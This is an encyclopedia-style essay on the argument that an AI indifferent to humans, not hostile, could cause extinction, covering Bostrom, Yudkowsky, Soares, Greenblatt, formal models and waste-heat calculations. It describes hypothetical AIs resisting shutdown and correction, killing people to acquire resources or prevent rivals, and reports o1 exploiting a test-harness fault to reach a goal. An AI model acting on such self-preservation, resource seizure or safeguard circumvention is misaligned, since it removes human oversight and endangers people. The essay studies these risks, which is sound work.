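# Indifference Rather Than Hostility as a Sufficient Cause of Human Extinction by AI

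## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A long-standing claim about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a very powerful AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. It would be enough for the AI to pursue goals that give no weight to human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the claim its best-known forms in the 2000s, and it is still central to the case against building such systems.

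The AI in this claim is a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and engineering. Nobody has built one yet. Extinction means the death of every human being. Lesser outcomes include mass death and disempowerment, in which people live on but permanently lose control over their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes similar distinctions. It explains that because human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, an argument for extinction, unlike one for a very large disaster, has to show why nobody would survive or adapt.

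### The conditional

The claim is that if an AI has overwhelming power, has goals it can always advance further with more resources, and gives humans no weight in its decisions, then humans will go extinct.

Overwhelming power means that no government, company or rival AI could stop the system. A thermostat also gives humans no weight, but it is harmless because it lacks this power. The condition on resources excludes an agent that would finish its task and stop, but it excludes fewer goals than one might expect. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more matter and energy to check the count, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but as long as the agent has no better use for the resources, it has a reason to keep acquiring them.

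A cause is sufficient if it guarantees the effect, and necessary if the effect cannot happen without it. The claim is that indifference is sufficient for extinction if the AI also has the power and the open-ended goals. If that is right, hostility is not necessary. Somebody might still build a hostile AI on purpose, and many indifferent agents are harmless because they are too weak or have no use for anything that people need.

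It is much easier to show that hostility is unnecessary than to show that indifference is sufficient, because one plausible story of a catastrophe without hostility is enough to show the former. Indifference is sufficient only if no AI that met the conditions would leave people alive.

### Weight on humans

It helps to put a number on how much human survival counts in an agent's goals. Suppose an agent ranks possible futures by a score (economists call the rule that assigns the scores a utility function), and suppose the score has the form

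score = G + w × H

where G measures everything else the agent wants, H is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they do not, and w is the weight on humans. A positive w is care and a w of zero is indifference. A negative w is hostility, or malice: the agent wants people to come to harm for its own sake.

Let c be the amount of G the agent loses by leaving humans alive. The agent spares them when w is larger than c. An indifferent agent therefore kills people if sparing them means losing any G, and leaves them alone if they are useful to it or if killing them would lose more G than it gained. A hostile agent would kill them even at some loss to its other aims. An agent with a small positive w spares them only if c is smaller still, and if c is always larger than w, it acts just as it would if w were zero. For that reason, "indifference" here covers weights too small to change what the agent does, as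 well as zero. The word refers only to the value of w; whether it makes sense to call a machine indifferent is a separate dispute.

A single number hides one difficulty. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that an AI with some human-like values does not necessarily place even a small positive weight on humans. It might value a few of the things that people value but have no preference for living people, in which case w is zero.

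### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

An agent that gives humans no weight can still harm them instrumentally, as a means to something else. A gardener, for example, kills slugs to save the lettuces but bears the slugs no grudge. Such an agent can also harm humans as a side effect, as a driver kills insects on the windscreen though their deaths do nothing for the journey. The difference is whether the victims' survival would hinder the agent. The gardener would lose the lettuces if the slugs survived, but the driver would arrive at the same time if the insects did.

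Writers on AI have described both instrumental harm and harm as a side effect. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It cannot win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, by killing them if they persist. This harm is instrumental. Omohundro attributes it to a gap in the robot's utility function, which gives no negative weight to murder and so in effect gives humans zero weight. Soares described side effects on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, saying that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Bostrom remarks in a footnote that humans might be threats to an AI and are certainly physical resources. Removing a threat and using a body as raw material are both instrumental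 harms.

### Two theses about goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues only because it helps with another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things a person wants.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not moral wisdom. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis could be true even if there are moral truths that move every fully rational being to act on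 them, because a system might be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp those truths.

This thesis supports the part of the claim in which a very capable AI gives humans no weight. It counters the idea that such an intelligent mind would surely care about them. As Bostrom notes, the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and does not imply that any given combination would be easy to build.

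Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The idea supports the argument that an AI could harm people without being hostile to them. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no preferences about people, but it can always use more matter and energy for computing, and it calculates more digits if nobody switches it off.

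Bostrom writes that an agent without easy ways to gather and convert resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals faces strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands. The claim excludes these cases by assuming that the AI has overwhelming power. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might also behave well for a long time, because it has an instrumental reason to cooperate with people as long as doing so yields more digits. Bostrom argues that its behaviour would change at once when it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

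### How the claim developed

The idea that people wrongly read human motives into machines appeared in this literature before its most famous example. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a chapter on getting "beyond anthropomorphism", with sections on retaliation and on selfishness as an evolved trait.

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts turning first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom leaves the reader to infer what happens to the people. He describes the programmers' mistake as failing to give the machine philanthropic goals.

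Making paperclips is an odd goal, and the example alone gives no reason to worry about an AI with a different one. Omohundro (2008) gave a reason in *The Basic AI Drives*, arguing that AI systems with harmless goals will not be harmless unless their designers take great care. He discussed both a chess robot and the general argument in a talk on the paper in Memphis that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). More space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, and a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which is vivid but attributes a human psychology to it. Bostrom later objected to the word "drive" for much the same reason, since it suggests an urge like those people feel.

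In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky made the deaths explicit and stated nearly the whole conditional. He imagines an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He writes that this would be fatal for people unless the AI chose the new arrangement specifically for its effects on things like biology and people.

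Bostrom's 2012 paper added careful wording of the two theses, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider audience. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call the book influential and draw on it, among other works, to reconstruct the standard reasoning, which involves no malice at any step. In this reasoning, people find it hard to specify what they want from an AI. The AI adopts instrumental goals such as self-preservation, and its abilities may quickly exceed those of humans as it improves itself. When its makers notice a problem and try to correct it, the AI resists, and by then they cannot win.

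By 2016, the view that the danger lies in AI's indifference rather than its hostility was close to standard among people who took the risk seriously. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, Amnon Eden concluded that nearly all informed accounts hold this view and reject the robot uprising seen in films. Eden had edited a volume of such accounts and knew the literature, though his conclusion depends partly on which accounts he counted as "informed".

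Yudkowsky and Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Their central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Reaching that conclusion from the claim about indifference requires a further premise, that current techniques would produce an AI that does not care about people in the right way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's argument but describe it as closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. They complain that it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

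Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, are more cautious. They call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question and write that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention. Poor objectives, unexpected behaviour in new situations, harmful use by people and unsafe incentives in institutions can all lead to disaster without a malevolent machine, though some of these disasters would involve human malice. This amounts to saying that hostility is unnecessary, but not that indifference is sufficient. They explicitly deny that every capable AI must seek power, and say that it depends on the system and the constraints around it. Omohundro had expected his drives in almost every sufficiently powerful system, and Bostrom's formal statement refers to "many intelligent agents".

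### The question the claim leaves open

Someone can accept the conditional and still think the danger is small, because the conditional leaves open how likely anyone is to build an indifferent superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, lists as separate points that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals and that building one that did would be lethally dangerous. The claim about indifference belongs under the second point.

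Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the point about likelihood. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. If Mitchell is right, the conditional could still be true without applying to any actual system. Bostrom leaned the other way in 2012, judging that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That judgement is a forecast about engineering that neither of his theses supports, and he made it years before developers began to train their most capable systems on vast amounts of human writing.

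## How an AI that gives humans no weight would come to kill them

The argument that indifference is sufficient for extinction has seven steps.

1. An AI has overwhelming power, so nobody can stop it.
2. It can always advance its goals further with more resources.
3. It gives humans no weight.
4. Leaving humans alive would cost it some resources, or put some at risk.
5. So it does things that kill people.
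6. Nobody survives those things.
7. So humans go extinct.

Steps 1 to 3 are the conditions that the claim assumes. Step 4 is the empirical claim that c, the amount an agent loses by leaving humans alive, is greater than zero. Step 6 is also an empirical claim, and it takes the argument from catastrophe to extinction.

Step 5 follows only if the AI notices what it would gain and acts on it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will follow it. A superintelligence plans better than any human by definition, so it would almost certainly notice a large gain, but it might never act on a tiny one.

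### Soares's answer to the doubter

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) defends step 4. The essay is a series of replies to someone who suspects that an indifferent AI would let people live because it had no particular reason to kill them. Soares says none of his points were new.

Soares begins with Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things also store energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight it receives in a day. An AI could use that energy to think faster or to launch its space probes sooner. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes launched earlier could reach more of them.

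Soares has two replies to the objection that ten days of sunlight is not much energy, so the AI could leave Earth alone and mine asteroids. First, if the AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the Sun's output, Earth freezes even if the AI never touches it. Second, the AI can use both Earth and the rest of the solar system. Earth is a small part of what an AI could have, but an AI that gives humans no weight will take that part too if the biosphere contains more energy than the AI would spend on getting it.

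Soares then adds a separate reason for the AI to kill humans, who have just built one superintelligence and might build another. They could not defeat the AI themselves, but a second superintelligence might. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than securing all of its infrastructure against an unknown rival, or than monitoring billions of people who were trying to evade surveillance.

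When the doubter objects that people do not kill all the cows, Soares answers that cows survive partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their matter into something more useful. An AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that needs no payment, would have no reason to keep the person alive for trade. He notes that horses became much rarer once people had cars. He leaves aside the hope that an AI would care about people a little, saying only that he expects even that to be very hard to produce.

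In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people but disagreed about why. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible. He thinks the by-products of rapid industry, which would wreck Earth's climate, matter much more than a Dyson sphere and are more plausible. He also thinks a war between AIs is more likely to kill people than an AI that does not care about them at all and kills them incidentally for resources. In a war, a side that delayed by a few days could lose most of what it might have won, so each side would have a strong reason not to slow down to spare people. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such wars.

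Soares complained that much of this was off topic, and he added a note to the essay clarifying that it deals only with an AI that is truly indifferent.

Soares's reasons and Christiano's correction give three ways people would die. The AI takes what they need to survive, its industry makes the planet unlivable, or it kills them because they could build a rival.

### Taking what people live on

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which no single AI seizes power. Robots become common as assistants, then win legal rights, then take over most jobs and elected offices. They become the main producers and customers, and stock markets rise and fall with industries in which robots serve robots. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable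 than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also increases. People protest, but they have few votes and little money. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining people have starved or died from other effects of the machine economy.

An AI that gives humans no weight would kill them mostly as a side effect of taking the land they use to grow food. If people could live without food, their survival would not hinder the AI. But they need food, so the AI would have to leave farmland alone to spare them, just as a driver would have to slow down to spare insects. The harm would be instrumental only if the AI used human bodies as fuel or raw material.

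Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would most likely kill humanity by taking resources. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, they expect an AI to consume the Earth in pursuit of some goal and wipe out humanity in the process.

People would probably resist rather than starve quietly. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some protesters turn violent, and the machines kill them as pests. John Clark Levin objects more generally that explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people while they passively let it happen. He thinks they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once. If he is right, a process that begins by killing people as a side effect would soon also involve killing them for instrumental reasons, such as to stop them from sabotaging solar farms, and this would still not require the AI to be hostile.

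### Industry that changes the planet

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. His examples include boiling the oceans, which would be purely a side effect because nobody gains anything from the heat.

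Waste heat from an AI's factories could kill people without the AI making any decision about them. An AI might not bother to harvest the small amount of extra energy in the biosphere, but its factories would warm their surroundings whether or not it had considered the people nearby.

Machines could make the planet dangerously hot if their energy use grew enough, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. When the energy comes from fuel or nuclear reactions, that heat adds to what the planet receives from the Sun. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) works out the consequences for any planet whose inhabitants use more and more energy. The paper considers technological species in general, including aliens, but the same physics applies to machines.

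According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so the waste heat comes to roughly 0.037 watts per square metre.

Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*. A tenth of that, 24 watts, is about 640 times today's waste heat. Energy use would have to double a little more than nine times to release that much heat.

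The heat that a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. Temperature therefore rises with the fourth root of the power that the planet has to shed. If T is today's surface temperature and q is waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, then

warming = T × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

Earth's average surface temperature is about 15 °C, or 288 kelvin. If q is 0.1, the fourth root of 1.1 is about 1.024, so the temperature rises by 288 × 0.024, or about 7 °C.

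The same formula gives the growth needed to reach higher temperatures. In the table, the slow case assumes that energy use grows by 1.7 per cent a year, as energy supply did in 2025. The fast case assumes that it doubles every year, a rate discussed below.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
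| 10% | 7 °C | 9.3 | about 380 | about 9 |
| 18% | 12 °C | 10.2 | about 420 | about 10 |
| 72% | 42 °C | 12.2 | about 500 | about 12 |

Balbi and Lingam cite earlier studies on the effects of such temperatures. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make the world's biodiversity collapse. With 12 °C of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet would enter a moist greenhouse state, in which it could lose much of its liquid water.

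For the fast case, Binder (2026) argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Binder starts from the US government's tables of what each industry buys from every other. If energy use grew as fast as output, waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs about a decade after such growth began.

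The formula gives the planet's eventual temperature, which it would reach only after the oceans had time to warm. It also ignores changes in the atmosphere, which Balbi and Lingam expect would add to the heat. They applied the formula to the waste heat that an earlier study had projected for industrial regions in 2100 and got 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in that study's climate simulations.

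Solar power heats the planet less. A panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, and in Balbi and Lingam's model this extra heat is at most 30 per cent of the power the panel collects. Perfect panels would have to cover almost a quarter of the globe, an area equal to about four fifths of all land, before they added 24 watts per square metre. An AI that relied on solar panels would take so much farmland that people would starve long before the planet became too hot for them.

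The calculation shows that after a dozen doublings, today's industry could make the oceans disappear. It does not predict that an AI would heat the planet, since an AI could also move its industry into space, or keep Earth cool because its machines worked better that way. But an AI that gives humans no weight would have no reason to stop at the temperature people can bear. It would stop when the heat interfered with its machines, and some machines can withstand far more heat than people can.

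In a 2023 *Noema* article on extinction, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues describe how plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this contributed to a mass extinction of three quarters of all species. The researchers use the case to show that the more intelligent species does not always win. It is also an example of organisms that wanted nothing causing death on an enormous scale.

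### Removing people who could build a rival

Killing people to prevent a second superintelligence is instrumental harm, because their survival is itself the problem. Critch and Tsimerman sort extinction scenarios by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and they would have to count this one as intended by the AI. The AI could still be indifferent to people, because it would have no objection to those who could not build anything dangerous.

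Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay, doubts that this motive would be strong. He argues that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being, and that the guards would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Christiano thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but that humans would pose negligible danger to a very powerful one.

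Their point weakens this route where the argument most needs it, because step 1 assumes that the AI already has overwhelming power, and an AI has most to fear from people before then. Soares can reply that even a small risk counts against leaving people alive, and that guarding against them uses resources for as long as they exist, whereas the AI has to kill them only once. That might be reason enough for an agent that gives humans no weight, but the advantage of killing them is much smaller than Soares's footnote about "clever antagonists at your rear" would suggest.

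### An AI that wants little

Step 2 assumes that the AI can always use more resources. Many people stop working once they have enough, and an AI might similarly run on a few gigawatts, finish its work and leave the rest of the world alone.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that developers would not be satisfied with such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped there, Meta or some other company would carry on. AI companies want systems that can cure cancer, and a system that gives up easily will not.

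He illustrates this with o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a computer security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that another fault gave it access to the system that ran the tests. It tried to repair the broken program, and when that failed, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text. Yudkowsky attributes this workaround to o1's training. OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which he says taught the model to solve hard problems by noticing errors, backing up and trying something else.

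The example supports a weaker claim than his argument needs. It shows a system being resourceful in pursuit of a limited goal. Once o1 had the text, it had done what it was told to do, and nothing in the story suggests that it would have gone on to seek ten thousand more. Developers have an obvious commercial reason to select for persistence within a task. It is less obvious that they would select for systems that keep seeking more after the task is over, though they might produce such systems by accident.

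Yudkowsky has two further arguments against expecting an AI to settle for limited resources. First, a lazy agent, one that accepts any outcome above some threshold, might find that the easiest way to meet the threshold is to build a maximiser, an agent that always seeks the best outcome available. Second, he expects training to give an AI a jumble of goals, and thinks at least one of them would probably be a goal that more energy could always advance.

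The first argument shows that an agent that accepts any good enough plan is not guaranteed to be safe. It may accept a plan to build a maximiser, but it may equally accept a harmless one, and the argument does not establish which it would find first. The second argument is a guess about what training produces, but it carries some weight because a single open-ended goal among many would be enough to create the danger.

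The objection is weaker if there are many AIs. Greenblatt points out that if several AIs share power and some of them want rapid industrial growth, the growth will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to prevent it. So AIs that are content without this growth would not protect people unless they also acted to prevent it.

Modest goals also leave the third route open. An AI that only wants to run on one solar panel forever could still lose the panel to a rival AI that humans build. Only an AI that finishes its task and doesn't care what happens afterwards avoids all three routes. An AI may never finish even a task that looks finite, as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips.

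### An AI that needs people

Richards and colleagues dispute this argument. They write that species have driven others extinct ("speciocide") by competing with them for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by altering the climate or habitat, which roughly matches the three routes above. They argue that AI in 2023 could do none of these on its own, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables and decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligence would presumably understand this dependence and preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

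This is an argument that c would be negative, so that even an indifferent AI would leave people alone.

They concede that full automation would change the position. If machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and all the logistics connecting them, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were unnecessary or a drain on resources. In 2023 they thought such an economy was unlikely for the foreseeable future, because robots were improving much more slowly than software. They also expected people to have a chance to intervene at each stage of automation.

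Binder disputes the forecast. He argues that robots will lag behind software only until AI can do the intellectual work of engineers, because such an AI could design the machinery it needs for physical work, and building that machinery is relatively straightforward.

Whoever is right about the date, the objection does not refute the claim that an AI with overwhelming power would kill people if it gave them no weight. An AI that needs people to repair its power stations does not have overwhelming power, because they can stop it by refusing to work. The objection does show that indifference would not be fatal until automation was far advanced, which gives people time.

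It is less certain how much use they could make of that time. An AI that expected to become independent later would have a reason to cooperate until then, so the stages before full automation might show nothing alarming. Companies would also have good reasons to welcome each stage. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, nobody is forced to accept the robots, which are patient, cheap and good company. Dependence also protects only the people an AI depends on, so a system that needed a few million technicians would have no reason on that account to preserve the other eight billion people.

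### From catastrophe to extinction

Everything so far supports step 5, that people die. Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for extinction, and they break the path to it into links: a hazardous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, overcome attempts to stop it, cause a catastrophe for civilisation, and then eliminate any remaining chances of survival. Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. People can survive without modern industry or government. Even losing a population able to have children would be a separate event from the death of the last person, since technology might still help the survivors.

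Many scenarios stop short of extinction. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and the farmland scenario ends with the deaths of most of the remaining humans. Some people herd animals, fish or live on islands that nobody wants for solar panels. An AI that took the world's good farmland would starve most of humanity but might leave those people alone for a long time.

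Removing potential rivals also stops short of extinction, but for a different reason. It gives the AI a motive to kill people who could build another superintelligence, which would require chip factories, electricity and many specialists. A few thousand survivors without any of these are no threat. The motive therefore fades as the killing succeeds, until the only remaining risk is the remote chance that the survivors' descendants might rebuild an industrial civilisation while a superintelligence is watching them. An exceptionally thorough AI might kill the survivors to eliminate that risk, but the argument from rivalry does not guarantee that it would.

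Greenblatt's rough estimates, which assume that misaligned AIs take over, follow the same pattern. He puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 per cent, after allowing for AIs that have some motive to keep people alive. In cases where industry has not already caused extinction, he guesses that killing during the takeover would claim about a quarter of all people on average, with only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He describes the estimates as low-effort and very speculative, so the difference between the two extinction figures is more informative than either figure alone.

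Changes to the whole planet come closest to what Sienicki and Sienicki ask for, because living far away wouldn't protect anyone from such changes. If an AI surrounds the Sun and blocks all light to Earth, remote islands freeze along with the cities. If it takes the entire biosphere, there is nothing left to herd or fish.

Industrial heat would kill everyone only if there were enough of it. With 7 °C of warming, people could still live in places that are cold today, but with 42 °C and the oceans disappearing, they could not live anywhere in the open. In the table above, fewer than three doublings of energy use separate these outcomes, which would take about 120 years at the present rate of growth, or three years if energy use doubled annually. People whose industry had caused 7 °C of warming would have strong reasons to stop before it reached 42 °C, whereas an indifferent AI would have a reason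 to stop only if the heat interfered with its own work.

People could then survive only in shelters. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive could boil the oceans and still house humans in a sealed refuge. Without that wish, survivors would have to build and power the refuge themselves, competing for energy and materials with an AI that had already taken everything else.

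## Mathematical models of goals that leave humans out

A mathematical model contains fewer assumptions than stories about starving farmers and boiling oceans, so it is easier to see which assumptions the deaths depend on.

### An AI with 100 units to spend

Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources and splits them between factories (x) and human habitat (h). It values the square root of x, so another factory always helps, but less than the one before. Humans survive if h is at least 10. The AI chooses the split with the highest

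score = √x + w × H, where x + h = 100

As before, w is the weight on humans, and it counts only if they survive.

If w is zero, the AI sets h to 0 and scores √100, or 10. Leaving humans their 10 units would reduce √x to √90, or about 9.49, a drop of about 0.51. The AI sets h to exactly 10 if the survival bonus exceeds that drop, and leaves it at 0 if the bonus is smaller. It does not set h to 5, because that would reduce the number of factories without saving anyone.

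An AI with a negative weight also sets h to 0, so an observer who saw only the split could not tell hostility from indifference. The difference would show if resources were plentiful. Suppose the factories could use no more than 80 units. An indifferent AI would lose nothing by leaving the other 20 to humans, though it would have no reason to. A hostile AI would make sure humans got less than 10.

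If humans need only a billionth of the total, which is a ten-millionth of a unit, sparing them lowers the AI's utility by about five billionths. A bonus of ten billionths is then more than enough to save them.

| Weight on humans | Humans need 10 units | Humans need a billionth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | they die | they die |
| 0 | they die | they die |
| 0.00000001 | they die | they live |
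| 1 | they live | they live |

When humans need a small fraction f of the resources, the AI gives up about 5 × f by sparing them, so the bonus required shrinks in proportion to f. If the weight is exactly zero, how little they need makes no difference. The model cannot establish how much humans would need in reality, or whether an AI would have some tiny positive weight.

The model leaves out human labour, so it does not cover an AI that still needs people to run its factories.

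### What happens to the things an objective omits

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the AI researcher Stuart Russell considers a system that optimises a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

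In the 100-unit model, n is 2, k is 1, and the extreme value is h = 0. The AI reduces h to zero because factories and habitat draw on the same budget. If habitat used nothing that factories could use, the AI would have no reason to reduce it. The result also depends on the AI wanting as much x as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on an AI safety research forum, points out that Russell's remark is not obviously true of a system that only has to bring its variables to ordinary, plausible values. An AI that aimed for only 50 units of factories could leave the habitat alone.

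Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world on the human's behalf, but the human can describe only J of the attributes to it, where J is less than L. The robot therefore works from a proxy, an objective that rises with each of the J attributes and ignores the rest. Every attribute uses some of a limited stock of resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its proxy score until it gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

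Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the world would not yet be in its final state.

This may do little damage if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives human welfare to or below any given level, however low, whichever incomplete proxy the human chose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this happens if and only if the possible states that are at least tolerable form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible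 or bad, so more of one good thing cannot indefinitely make up for the loss of another. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, which gives a welfare of 20. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, so welfare is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, welfare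 rises at first, levels off and then falls, so designers who judged the system by its early results would think it was working.

If one attribute is the number of people alive, with a minimum of zero, and the robot's objective omits it, the theorem implies that nobody is left alive in any final state the world settles into. But the model assumes that every attribute uses resources the robot could put toward its objective. For survival, this is the disputed claim that sparing people always leaves an AI less able to achieve its goals. The model also assumes that the robot never stops optimising and that nobody interferes. The theorem shows that extinction follows from these assumptions, but it gives no new reason to believe them. It also applies when the objective omits something other than survival. A robot whose objective included human survival but not human freedom might keep people alive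 with as little freedom as possible, which is closer to disempowerment than to extinction.

### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers could require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy would then be a real gain for the human. They concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve many attributes that nobody has specified.

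The other remedy is for the human to inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. Inspection alone does not guarantee against a loss, because a robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first inspection. The only way to be sure of avoiding a loss would be to switch the robot off immediately. The remedy works if the robot is also efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for its objective, and if it changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The human can then name the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the robot improve them a little, and name new ones. If the robot also preserves the attributes its objective omits, this process leads to the best state the world allows.

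Inspections help only as long as the robot lets people change its objective, and an AI with overwhelming power could refuse. The remedy can therefore keep people from ever facing such an AI with a bad objective, but it can't help them once they do.

Designers can also go wrong by putting too much into an objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal and a small one for reaching an instrumental goal. In its main example, reaching the final goal commits the agent to a very long time in an unrewarding state. The agent gets more reward on average by staying at the instrumental goal forever, even when the reward there is only a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. Similarly, a designer who gave an AI some reward for acquiring resources might produce one that never did anything else.

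### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The best-known theorems in this area concern whether an AI would let people switch it off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether the worry about power-seeking AI comes from people projecting human instincts onto machines. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

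They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

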